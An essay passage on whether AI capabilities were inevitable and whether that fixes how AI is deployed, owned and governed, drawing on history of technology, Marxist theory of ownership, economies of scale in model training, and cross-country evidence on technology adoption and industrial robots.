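# Convergent AI capabilities and the choice of how they are deployed, owned and governed

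## What does it mean to say that an AI capability would have arrived anyway?

Several companies, in more than one country, now sell AI systems that do much the same things, such as writing software, answering customers and summarising documents. Many people conclude that these abilities would have appeared sooner or later, whoever had built them. When different starting points or developers lead to the same result, the pattern is called convergence. Evidence about what AI can do may be of little use in judging whether the layoffs, the ownership of the systems and the laws that apply to them were also inevitable, though people often conclude that they were.

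Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic, shapes society, or both. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, most specialists prefer accounts in which society shapes technology, while nearly every influential American who speaks about AI treats it as fundamentally out of control.

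Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without a sudden takeover. Those who fear it think institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI would end this dependence no matter who owned the AI.

### Four claims about one clerk

Take an AI system that can do the job of a clerk in an insurance office. It reads a claim, checks it against the policy, asks the customer for a missing receipt, works out the payment and files the record. Someone who calls this system inevitable may mean any of four things:

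1. Capability: some system able to do this work would have appeared.
2. Deployment: insurers would have used it to replace clerks. They could instead have used it to clear the backlog while clerks went on making the decisions.
3. Ownership: the same kind of owner would have held it. An AI company might rent it out by the month, or an insurer might run an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the trained parameters) on its own computers, or a public agency might own it.
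4. Governance: the same laws, contracts and company rules would have surrounded it, for instance on whether a person must review every refused claim and who pays for a mistake.

A capability has to exist before anyone can deploy, own or govern it, but its existence does not by itself determine how they will do so. As an invented example, someone might be certain that the capability would have appeared, and on that basis give the claim about deployment a probability of 80 percent. They might also give the claims about ownership and governance 80 percent each, assuming in each case that all the earlier claims hold. The probability that all the claims are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Someone who believes that competition pushes all societies the same way, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast,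 would put the three figures higher. But they would need a theory of competition to justify this, because a list of laboratories that have built similar models would not be enough.

*Human agency at stake*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction between two claims in an essay by the AI start-up Mechanize. The first is that people discover technologies rather than create them, and the second is that we do not control our technological path. A person could accept the first and still think that we have a good deal of say over what happens next.

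### Changing one thing in the past

"It would have happened anyway" is a claim about a history that did not take place. To test it, we imagine changing part of the actual history, such as removing the inventor, firm or country, and ask whether the result would still occur, when, and in what form. Without the company that first sold the clerk system, a rival might have sold one eight months later. The system might also have taken a different form if the rival had designed it for hospitals, leaving insurers to adapt it.

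Contingency, the dependence of a result on events that could have gone otherwise, comes in degrees. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Ben-Menahem defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Contingency in this sense differs from chance. An insurer's decision to dismiss its clerks has causes, but if it depends on who attended one budget meeting, it is highly contingent without being random. Under this definition, historians can also say that a person's action made a difference without first settling whether the will is free.

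Whether an AI capability would have arrived anyway depends on what one imagines removing from history. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Mokyr (2001) argues that people who discuss inevitable invention usually ask whether we would have the lightbulb without Edison, when they should ask whether other cultures would have developed it if the West had never discovered electricity. He thinks they basically would not have. He finds contingency at three points: the knowledge of nature behind an invention may never emerge, nobody may turn it into a working technique, and a society may not adopt the technique once it is available. In the case of AI, the clerk system would very probably still have arrived without any one laboratory, but we can't be confident that it would have arrived without the chip industry or fifty years of published computer science. Most people who call AI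 capabilities inevitable seem to be imagining only the missing laboratory, so their claim is more modest than it sounds and more likely to be true.

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) quantifies this idea for a feature of the world and an event that helped to bring it about. Persistence is the time T for which the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is ΔT/T, the share of that time due to the event. It is 1 if the feature would never have existed otherwise and 0 if the event made no difference to its duration. Significance is ΔV/ΔT, the value added per unit of extra time. The product of the three is ΔV, the total value the event added. In the paper's worked example, a feature contributes 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in periods two and three regardless, and the event adds periods one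 and four. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is 1/2 and significance is 9/2. Their product is 9, which equals the value contributed in the two added periods (1 + 8).

Suppose that one company launches the clerk system two years before a rival would have, and that such systems stay in use for fifty years after the launch. The contingency of the capability on the launch is 2/50, or 0.04. Suppose also that the company's contracts forbid insurers to inspect how the system reaches its decisions, that this clause becomes standard for thirty years, and that no rival would have thought of it. The contingency of the clause is 30/30, or 1. Someone who looked only at the capability would conclude that the company had almost no influence.

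The basic formula works badly when an event changes a system's form but not how long it lasts. If the clerk system would have lasted the same fifty years either way, ΔT is zero, so contingency is zero and significance requires a division by zero, even if one version of the system does twice as much good each year as the other. MacAskill and colleagues also sketch an alternative in which contingency is ΔV/V, the share of the feature's value that is due to the event. By this measure, a rule that raises the system's yearly value from 1 to 2 for fifty years has a contingency of 50/100, or one half, even though the system would have arrived on the same day without the rule. This measure is more useful for questions about arrangements, though MacAskill and colleagues warn that it is harder to estimate.

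### The function and the form

How we describe a result also affects whether it looks inevitable. The technology writer Kevin Kelly holds that an invention's general function is far more predictable than its particular form. In *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, he says that the electric incandescent lightbulb was inevitable, but that the specific design with a coil of tungsten inside an oval vacuum was not. He cites historians who list 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material and base.

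Kelly's best case comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept research teams apart. Six teams (one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union, and three in the United States) independently found the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a nuclear chain reaction. The teams used different notation, and four of them largely ignored the formula as theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build a bomb. Kelly says that the formula was indisputably inevitable at that time. The qualifier "at that time" is important because all six teams had learned the same pre-war physics, and Mokyr would ask about that physics. Still, the case is good evidence that groups can converge on a piece of knowledge and then use it differently. In an earlier web version of the chapter, *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly adds that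 a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris produced a transistor two months after Bell Labs did, and that Westinghouse then closed the laboratory because it foresaw no home market. He concedes there that the particulars often matter more to us than the inevitable part.

Whether a capability would have arrived anyway depends on how specifically it is described. Almost any possible history would include "machines that help with office work", but almost none would include "a model with exactly this many parameters, released this spring". Anyone who picks the description after looking at the answer can therefore reach whichever conclusion they like. The honest procedure is to choose the description beforehand, with enough detail to cover the consequence in dispute. If the dispute is about clerks' jobs, the description should include whether clerks still have work, but it can leave out how the model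 represents a sentence.

The hard cases are those in which capability and deployment are difficult to separate. "Language models that write code" describes only a function, and probably any developer that trains a large enough model on text from the internet will arrive at it, because that text contains a great deal of code. "Agents built to replace workers" describes both a function and a purpose. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes Mechanize's determinism by quoting a passage in which the company itself describes a choice between agents that automate entire jobs and AI tools. One workable test of whether these are two capabilities or two uses of one is whether the same system, unaltered, could serve either purpose. If an insurer can switch a system from deciding claims to drafting decisions for a clerk by changing a setting, the difference is one of deployment. If the developer spent two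 years training the system to work unattended for days, and would have trained something else for a market of assistants, the capability itself is different. Real products will often involve both kinds of difference. Even so, a person who includes "replaces clerks" in the description of the capability has assumed the deployment claim without arguing for it.

### Parallel inventions and missing ones

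In simultaneous invention, two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both applied to patent the telephone on February 14, 1876. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected such cases from 1420 to 1901, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with others into 1,546 cases. According to Kelly's *Convergence*, Simonton found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three, four or more finders followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events in a large pool, which suggests that who found what was close to random. Many less famous researchers report the same experience. In Warren Hagstrom's 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, 46 percent believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 percent three times or more.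 If inventors are this replaceable, the argument goes, an invention would still arrive without any one of them, as convergence predicts.

The statistics are weaker evidence that a discovery was inevitable than they seem. If the number of people who make each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, nobody makes about 37 percent of them, and no catalogue of inventions can list those. Wide use is also weak evidence, because people copy. Farming and calendars arose repeatedly, but according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, a single hunter may have invented the bow and everyone else adopted it.

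Some writers go further and hold that capabilities themselves are contingent. *No True Scotland*, an essay by Maas on the blog criticalmaas, describes premodern societies that lacked supposedly basic technologies or built unfamiliar ones. Cahokia in North America became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without a writing system, and Pacific island navigators made charts out of sticks. Maas finds problems with five ways of arguing that such societies were not proper technological civilisations. For example, if a civilisation is defined as a society with certain technologies, it is circular to observe that all civilisations converged on them. Another definition counts only societies that led towards the industrial revolution, but historians still disagree about what caused it, so nobody can say which earlier technologies were necessary. Maas accepts that we can learn more about our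 own society from recent and similar ones.

The developers of the clerk system share chips, published research and much of their training data, so the absence of writing at Cahokia bears on whether our whole line of technology had to exist, but hardly at all on whether a second laboratory would have followed the first. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a reason to expect breakthroughs to arrive within a fairly narrow window of time. The idea of training neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, came well before computing was cheap enough to make much use of it. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so the breakthrough was unlikely to take long. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a middle position on technology in general. He suspects that major paradigms turn up eventually in some form, while policy can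 have a large effect on timing, sequence and details. That seems about right for AI capabilities when they are described by function, over a span of years and with today's science held fixed.

### Contingent does not mean chosen

Even if the arrangements around the clerk system could have gone differently, it does not follow that anyone could have steered them. Mokyr mentions the potato blight spores that crossed from the United States to Flanders in a ship in 1845 and reached Ireland by an unknown route. That accident changed the course of Irish history, but no one chose it, and no one could have prevented it with the knowledge of the day.

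Technology can work in the same way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe relays a warning from the technology theorist Langdon Winner that a society which adds one invention to another may end up on a "sea of unintended consequences", where neither an underlying structure nor anyone's choices determine its course. Suppose each insurer gives simple claims to an AI system because doing so is cheap and harmless. Trainees used to learn the work on those claims, so insurers stop hiring trainees. Fifteen years later, the experienced clerks retire, and nobody is left who can tell whether the system decides difficult claims correctly. No insurer wanted that outcome, and a slightly different early product might have avoided it.

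An arrangement is open to choice only if it is contingent and some identifiable group could deliberately change it without giving up too much. A regulator who saw the problem in the second year could have required insurers to keep training people on a share of the simple claims, although some payments would have been slower. By the fifteenth year this would have been harder, because the regulator would first have had to find someone able to teach them.

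## Does what a technology does dictate who must own and run it?

In the insurance example, action by the regulator in the second year could have helped only because the technology allowed more than one arrangement. Several influential writers have thought that what some technologies do largely determines who must be in charge of them. If that were true of AI, anyone who accepted that the capability was inevitable would also have to accept a particular kind of owner.

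The owner of a system holds the legal rights to it, its hardware and its income, while the people who run it decide from day to day who does what and when. These can be different parties, as when a town owns a tram line and hires a company to run it. Writers who switch between owning and running without saying so make their case look stronger than it is.

### The cotton mill after the revolution

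In 1872 many socialists condemned authority in every form, and Engels, in *On Authority*, set out to show that modern industry cannot do without it. He defines authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, which always involves subordination. He then grants his opponents' demands on ownership, supposing that a revolution has removed the capitalists and that the workers collectively own the land and the machines. He asks whether authority would then have disappeared or only changed its form.

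Engels's main example is a cotton-spinning mill, where cotton passes through at least six successive operations, mostly in different rooms, before it becomes thread. An engineer looks after the steam engine, mechanics make repairs, and other labourers carry the product from room to room. If the people who prepare the cotton arrive two hours late, the spinners have nothing to spin, so the workers have to agree on their hours and then keep them. Questions about methods and materials also come up in each room. A delegate or a majority vote may settle them, but either way a worker who disagrees has to give in. Engels concludes that large-scale machinery is "much more despotic" than small employers ever were. His other examples are the railway, where ignoring the timetable causes accidents, and a ship in danger at sea, where everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person.

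Engels's opponents replied that the workers would only be giving their delegate a commission, not authority. Engels answered that they had merely renamed authority but believed they had changed it.

Engels's argument is a good one, but it is about who runs the mill rather than who owns it. He assumes from the start that the workers own it, and so takes for granted that the same machines can have different owners. He even leaves open whether a manager, a committee or a vote decides how the mill is run. The steam engine requires people to coordinate and those who are overruled to comply, but it does not determine who keeps the profit. The same is true of an AI system that does a clerk's work. An insurer, a public agency or a cooperative of former clerks could own it, and in each case somebody would have to decide when to install an update, and staff who preferred the old version would have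 to accept the new one.

Automation may also weaken the part of the argument that does hold. The mill needed discipline because hundreds of people had to work in step. A system that processes claims by itself does not need staff to keep a shared schedule. It leaves fewer workers to command, although whoever directs the system may control much more through it.

### How technology might explain ownership

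In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), written against the French socialist Proudhon, Marx says that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. He reasons that when people acquire new productive forces, they change how they produce, which changes how they earn a living and, as a result, all their social relations.

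Marx wrote the line while attacking economists who called feudal institutions artificial and capitalist ones natural, though readers often take it to mean that a technology determines who owns it. He wanted to show that capitalist ownership was temporary too. He expected the working class to take over the productive forces developed under capitalism and build a classless association. So by his own account, steam-driven industry would have at least two successive kinds of owner.

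The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned these remarks into a precise theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). Leopold describes the theory's parts in *Analytical Marxism*. The productive forces are tools, raw materials and premises, together with workers' strength, skill and technical knowledge. The relations of production are the powers that people have, or lack, over those forces. Together, these relations make up a society's economic structure, which explains its laws and politics.

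Marx says that the productive forces explain the economic structure. He also says that the structure can greatly speed up or obstruct the development of those forces. These claims seem to conflict, because if private ownership made technology grow, it is hard to see how technology could explain private ownership.

Cohen's solution is functional explanation, which explains a thing by its effect. His standard example is that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones facilitate flight. The fact that such bones would help birds fly explains why birds have them, so a later effect doesn't have to cause an earlier event. More generally, an event occurred because, in that situation, an event of that kind would have a certain effect.

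Cohen applies this to history in four steps:

1. The productive forces tend to grow over time. One can measure the growth by how much less labour people need to meet their basic needs.
2. At any given level of the forces, some economic structures would promote further growth and others would hold it back.
3. A structure that promotes growth lasts, and it lasts because it promotes growth.
4. Eventually the forces outgrow the structure, which then "fetters" them. A class with the capacity to bring in a new structure does so, and growth resumes.

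In this way the structure can affect technology while technology still explains the structure. Cohen ties the main stages of history to the size of the surplus, which is what is left after people have met their basic needs. With no surplus, nobody can live off the labour of others, so society has no classes. Some surplus makes a class society possible, a larger one makes capitalism possible, and a massive one makes a modern classless society possible.

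A functional explanation of today's AI industry would be that private companies own the leading models because private ownership makes AI improve fastest. This is true only if private ownership does have that effect and the effect is why companies own the models. People who defend the explanation usually argue for the first claim and assume the second. But a thing's benefits don't always explain why it exists. Noses, for example, hold up glasses well but didn't evolve to do so. Companies might own the models simply because they had the money at a time when governments were not interested. In that case, private ownership could still be very good for progress, but this benefit would not explain why companies own the models.

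The social theorist Jon Elster objected to the whole method because he holds that an explanation of a social pattern must show, at least in outline, how individuals' choices produce it. He argued that biologists can meet a requirement like this but Marxists had not. Leopold reports that Cohen replied that the Darwinian explanation of hollow bones was already excellent in the nineteenth century, before genetics improved it. The seminar notes *Interrogations #9. Functional Explanation* summarize Cohen's concession that such explanations show why but not how.

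The reply is only half convincing. Nineteenth-century Darwinians did not know how inheritance worked, but they had a mechanism for selection, since birds that flew badly left fewer offspring. Cohen needs a similar mechanism to remove badly suited forms of ownership. Competition between firms and between states is the obvious candidate, but how strongly it pushes societies in one direction is an empirical question that his theory can't settle.

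### When several forms of ownership fit

Even if Cohen is right that forms of ownership survive because they suit the productive forces, more than one form might suit them. Leopold describes an elaboration of Cohen's thesis by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright and his co-authors, in which a given level of the forces is compatible only with a certain type, "or with limited types", of economic structure. If more than one type is compatible, the level of the forces does not explain why a society has one of them rather than another. Similarly, the needs of flight explain why flying animals have light, strong frames, but not why birds have hollow bones and bats do not.

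If the AI clerk system improved by 20 percent a year under either a private company or a public agency, but by only 5 percent under a cooperative, Cohen's theory would predict trouble for the cooperative. It would give no reason to expect the company to prevail over the agency, so politics, or which of them started first, would decide between them.

If the agency managed only 18 percent, the answer would depend on how large a shortfall counts as a fetter. If any shortfall is fatal, only the single best form of ownership can survive, and it is hard to explain why family farms, state railways and listed companies have existed side by side for so long. If only a near standstill is fatal, most forms survive and the theory rules out very little. Someone who argues that a technology dictates who owns it would have to show that exactly one form keeps up. The success of private AI companies isn't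 enough to show this, because well-funded alternatives would also have to try and fail.

### Requiring an arrangement and merely suiting it

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) distinguishes the claim that a technology requires a particular political arrangement to work from the weaker claim that it is strongly compatible with one. Winner's example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which needs a strict chain of command under any kind of government. His example of compatibility is solar power. Its advocates thought it suited local, democratic control because people can build it in small units, but they did not claim that it would fail without such control.

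Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system from conditions in the society around it. Engels's claim is about conditions inside the mill, so a country could have strict discipline in its factories and free elections outside them. But Winner doubted that the two sets of conditions would always stay separate. He worried that if reactors came to run on plutonium, the fear of theft would lead governments to put workers and ordinary citizens under surveillance.

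The farming examples in keller's *Water Above the Ocean* fit this scheme. The essay is a reply to Mechanize, and keller, a self-described technodeterminist, thinks that how a society produces things goes a long way toward predicting what the society is like. Rice needs irrigation that a larger group funds and controls, and the farmers have to coordinate when they drain their fields. Wheat suits family farms better. Rice farming comes close to requiring coordination, but a village council, a landlord or a state could do the coordinating, so here too the crop constrains how people run the fields more than who owns them.

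We can test whether a system requires a particular arrangement by changing one part of that arrangement and asking whether the system would stop working. Cutting off the electricity would stop the clerk system. But if the insurer transferred it to a public agency overnight, with the same staff and computers, it would process the same claims the next morning, so it does not require private ownership to operate. It is harder to say whether the agency would still be paying for improvements five years later, which is a question about compatibility.

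Some AI systems may resemble nuclear weapons more closely. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its holder would need tight control over who can copy it, with guards, records and a short list of people who have access. These controls affect how a laboratory is run, but a company, a ministry or an international body could own the laboratory and apply them. Only states own nuclear weapons, but the physics of the bomb does not explain this by itself. States have decided not to let anyone else have them, and they could decide the same about a model.

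### Why training at the frontier favours scale

The best argument that AI favors a particular kind of owner starts from cost. Training the largest foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks, costs more than a billion dollars, according to *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025). A developer pays this cost once, however many customers it serves. To recover $1 billion, it needs $1,000 from each customer if it has one million of them, but only $10 from each if it has 100 million. The developer with more customers can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

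Computing adds to the advantage of size. During training, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and must combine their results before the next step, so one slow connection delays them all. Developers therefore pack the chips into large clusters with very fast links, and each cluster needs a lot of electrical power in one place. A hundred small data centres with ordinary internet connections can't easily replace such a cluster, even if they have the same number of chips in total.

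The economics of data may also favour concentration. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that a competitive market drives the price of information towards zero, because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Journalists and researchers who produce information then earn little from it, while those with the means to gather, process and control large amounts of it capture most of its value. Vincent et al. see no natural limit to this process, because two large holdings of information are worth more combined than separately. They call its extreme the "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or even one, would hold most financial, informational and market power.

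That is a theoretical argument in a position paper, and part of the same theory works against concentration. AI companies also find it hard to stop others from copying them, and Vincent and colleagues themselves mention that laboratories train models on the output of their rivals' leading models. The need for expertise favors concentration, because few engineers have ever managed a training run of the largest size, and they can learn to do it only at the few places that have the clusters. But when engineers change jobs, that expertise spreads, because their new employer gets much of what they learned.

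The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra conclude in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that economies of scale and scope may make the market for AI models more concentrated, though they describe competition among the leading developers as fierce. The economies of scope arise because one model can serve insurers, lawyers and programmers, so its developer doesn't have to pay to train a separate model for each trade.

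The number of developers that can survive depends on both the size of the market and the cost of training. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year beyond the cost of serving them, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion a year. Twelve developers of equal size could then break even. If the cost rises to $20 billion and the market does not grow, only three can. If the market also grows fourfold, twelve can break even again. A high cost of training is therefore good evidence that there will not be hundreds of frontier developers, but weak evidence that there will be only one.

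### One cluster and several possible owners

None of this determines who owns the cluster. A listed company could own it, sell access and pay the profits to its shareholders. A ministry could own it, fund it from taxes and decide which departments may use it. A consortium of universities or insurers could share the cost and divide the computing time among its members. A public body with its own charter, like a national library, could run it with government money but without daily instructions from ministers.

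The chips, power supply and engineers' shifts could be identical in all four cases, but in each case a different group could direct or withhold the system, and different people would receive the income. CERN's particle accelerator is about as concentrated as a technology can get, yet European governments fund it jointly. The card network Visa belonged to its member banks until it sold shares to the public in 2008, and shops kept accepting the same cards.

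Someone might object that only private investors will commit such sums quickly, on the chance of a large profit, while a ministry has to wait for a budget and a consortium for all its members to agree. This is a serious point where speed matters, but it is a claim about compatibility, and it depends on politics, because governments have found very large sums for weapons and space flight when they wanted to. Vincent and colleagues also object to public control on political grounds. They mention direct public ownership as one form of top-down regulation and doubt that such regulation can solve the problem, since AI laboratories have a lot of political influence and countries find it difficult to coordinate. Those may be good reasons to expect private ownership to continue, but they don't show that the technology requires it.

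The argument from cost also applies much less to the systems that developers build on top of foundation models. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community-based process can realistically raise the capital or reach the scale needed to train a foundation model. They focus instead on adapting existing models to a particular trade or community, where local knowledge shapes the data and users can negotiate how the system should behave. They draw on Scandinavian participatory design, which began in the 1970s when trade unions and researchers worked together to give employees a say in how automation entered their workplaces. They also cite an earlier example of participation on a larger scale, a project that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training.

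In an insurance office, clerks might help decide which claims the system may settle alone and which it must pass to a person. But in the research that Elmqvist and colleagues review, most participation in AI projects comes after developers have made the central design decisions. And if the version the clerks helped shape depends on a model rented from a distant company, that company can raise the price or withdraw the model.

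### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models reduce that dependence, because an insurer can keep a copy and run it indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If that is right, the owners of the best models have exclusive control of any given level of ability for only a few months.

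Whether a four-month lag is short depends on what people use the model for and how fast the technology is improving. An insurer's system for checking claims against policies is just as useful when a better model exists elsewhere, but four months could decide a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks. If abilities doubled every four months, open models four months behind would always be half as capable as the leaders, even though they kept passing the leaders' old results.

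Vincent and colleagues give two reasons why open models may fail to spread power. The best closed models might keep or extend their lead, and people might need capital to use open models or profit from them. An insurer with a million claims a year can download an open model's parameters for free, but it still has to buy or rent chips to run the model on those claims. A small mutual insurer may find it cheaper to rent a closed model. Training an open-weight model at the frontier costs about as much as training a closed one, so most publishers of open models are also large companies. They can stop releasing new versions, although they can't take back the ones they have already released.

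Public institutions have begun to train their own models. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, and published how they trained it. Apertus shows that training a useful language model does not require private ownership. It was well behind the leading commercial systems, but the Swiss institutions also had far less money for this work than the largest companies, so it remains unclear whether a public body can keep up with the frontier. To learn whether public ownership itself slows progress, we would have to compare projects with similar budgets.

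### Does it matter who gets there first?

People who lead AI laboratories often defend building systems they consider dangerous by arguing that somebody will build them anyway, so it is better if a careful developer is ahead. Anyone who argues this treats the capability as inevitable but its ownership and use as open. They therefore cannot also believe that the technology dictates them, because a careful developer would then end up doing the same things as a careless one.

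The argument that a careful laboratory should lead because the capability is coming anyway also assumes that who leads makes a difference, and that the difference outlasts the lead. Suppose a careful laboratory is four months ahead of a careless one. For those four months, insurers can buy only the careful laboratory's clerk system, which passes every doubtful claim to a person. Then the careless laboratory releases a cheaper system that refuses doubtful claims automatically, and insurers switch. The careful laboratory has delayed the bad outcome by four months, which is worth something but much less than its founders hoped for.

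The laboratory could have done more by using the four months to make a lasting change. A regulator might have seen its system at work and made human review compulsory for everyone. The laboratory might have published a cheap method for detecting wrongful refusals, which its rival then adopted. The lead could also reinforce itself if the system can help build its successor. Four months might then grow into a year, and eventually into a position that no rival can challenge. A state that was four months ahead might gain a lasting military advantage. In each case, the laboratory or state would need a different reason to expect the effect to last. The self-reinforcing lead is the most important case and the least certain, because everything that helps rivals catch up, such as copied outputs and engineers who change jobs, works against it.

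History offers some evidence that the route to an outcome can have lasting effects, even when the outcome is inevitable. keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire because it was too small and the empire cost too much to run. Yet its colonies became independent in very different ways. America broke away rapidly, Canada and Australia gained power slowly and peacefully, and in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The essay traces America's unusually strong protection of free speech, which persists two centuries later, to the priorities of the 1780s.

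The comparison is weaker for two laboratories than for several countries. America's route to independence did not displace Canada's, since each country kept its own territory and institutions. AI developers, however, sell to the same customers, who can leave a careful developer as soon as a rival offers something cheaper. Keller makes the argument about states, hoping that liberal democracies with free and fair elections will control AI. A company that is careful at the start of a race also may not stay careful, because its founders can leave, its investors can replace the board, and a larger company can buy it.

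Joining the race can also do harm, because a new competitor may make the others hurry. keller objects to people who speed up AI and then describe themselves as carried along by it, because a faster arrival leaves society less time to adapt and prepare. If the careful laboratory brings the clerk system forward by a year and then stays four months ahead, insurers, regulators and clerks lose a year of preparation. In return, they get four months of better behaviour and whatever the laboratory manages to make permanent in that time.

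## Has the same technology been used and owned differently in different countries?

If a technology determined how people use and own it, every country that adopted it would end up with much the same arrangements. We can check this against the history of older technologies. A good comparison needs countries that used and owned the same technology differently, and it has to rule out the possibility that some couldn't afford to do what the others did.

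### Arrival and use over two centuries

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two hundred years. These range from the spinning mule of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983, and include railways, tractors and heart surgery. For each technology in each country, they estimated the adoption lag (the number of years between the invention and its arrival there) and the intensity of use (how much the country used the technology once it had arrived).

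Late adoption and low intensity of use are hard to separate, because either could explain why a country had few telephones in 1950. Comin and Mestieri use the shape of the growth curve to distinguish them. In their model, the logarithm of the amount in use depends partly on ln(t − τ − D), where t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. A logarithm rises steeply and then flattens, so a curve that is still flattening quickly indicates that the country started recently. Low intensity of use instead lowers the whole curve by a constant amount.

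If a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years and another after 30, the logarithmic terms for years since arrival are ln 30 and ln 10 in 1940, a gap of 1.10. By 2030 they are ln 120 and ln 100, a gap of 0.18. The effect of a late start fades, and any remaining difference is in how intensively the countries use the technology.

The method assumes the curve bends the same way everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri relaxed this assumption, in 94 percent of cases they could not reject a common curvature. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly because the records began too late to show the bend.

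Over time, non-Western countries have come closer to Western ones in how soon they get new technologies, but have fallen further behind in how intensively they use them. According to fitted trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 79 years to reach a typical non-Western country and 37 years to reach a typical Western one (Japan is counted as Western). For a technology invented in 1983, the figures are about 14 and 11 years. Non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55 percent as intensively as Western countries did, and one from 1983 only about 24 percent as intensively. The trend in use is much looser than the trend in arrival, since the year of invention explains 41 percent of the variation in non-Western lags and only 11 percent of the variation in non-Western intensity.

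The closest quantitative parallel to the question about AI comes from research that measures separately whether a technology reached a country and how much people there used it. Countries can get the same machines at nearly the same time and then differ a great deal in how much they use them. But the research measures only quantity, so a thousand tractors on collective farms count the same as a thousand on family farms.

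Countries with low use also didn't necessarily choose it. Comin and Mestieri's main estimate adjusts for income by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to it. When they let demand rise faster, the yearly decline in relative intensity eased only from 0.50 to 0.44 percent. Poverty can still limit use in ways this adjustment misses. Cars are of little use without roads, and a farmer who can't borrow can't buy a tractor even if it would pay for itself. The intensity measure combines these obstacles with political ones, such as restrictions that an interest group gets the government to impose, and Comin and Mestieri say they don't try to explain why use diverged. Low use probably also contributes to poverty. In their simulations, differences in adoption and use account for about three quarters of the widening of the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820.

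The divergence may also have ended for some recent technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, added electric cars, solar and wind power and three generations of mobile network. For technologies invented before 1990, the intensity of use in developing countries relative to rich countries still fell by about 0.3 percent with each later year of invention. For the three mobile networks, all of them newer, it rose by about 1.2 percent per year of invention, and developing countries reached 135 percent of the rich-country level for 4G. But the data for these networks measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Coverage can't exceed 100 percent of people, so the gap has to close once networks reach most of the world. I wouldn't put much weight on a reversal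 based on three technologies measured this way.

### Industrial robots in two rich countries

Comparing two rich countries mostly rules out poverty as an explanation for their differences. The United States and Germany both bought large numbers of industrial robots, programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble without an operator. Economists have studied the effects in both countries with nearly the same method.

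*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets across the United States, and *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) did the same for 402 German districts. Robots are counted by industry and country but not by local area, so both papers predicted the number in each area from its mix of industries. German carmakers, for example, added more than 100 robots per thousand workers between 1994 and 2014, so a district with a tenth of its jobs in car manufacturing had a predicted increase of more than 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry alone. Both papers then tested whether jobs and wages grew more slowly in areas with more predicted robots.

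A change in local demand for cars might raise or lower both employment and robot purchases. Dauth and colleagues therefore used robot purchases in the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the increase that came from better robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked that the most exposed American areas were not already on a different path before 1990, and that imports and other computer equipment did not explain the results.

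| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1990–2007 | 1994–2014 |
| Jobs per added robot | −3.3 | +0.3 (−1.7 in manufacturing, +2.0 elsewhere) |
| Average wages, for one more robot per 1,000 workers | −0.42% | −0.04% |

MIT News reported the American job figure, and MIT Sloan reported the wage figure and put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. Robots also displaced factory workers in Germany, but other employers added about as many jobs, mainly at firms that sell services such as cleaning, security and computing to other businesses.

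The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Neither the German estimate for manufacturing nor the one for services is statistically significant at the usual level when Dauth and colleagues use their stricter margin of error. For total jobs relative to population, the wider of their two reported margins runs from a loss of about four jobs per robot to a gain of between four and five, which includes the American figure of 3.3 lost jobs. Comparisons between districts are also poor at measuring national totals, because they miss effects that all districts share.

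### Do labour institutions explain the difference?

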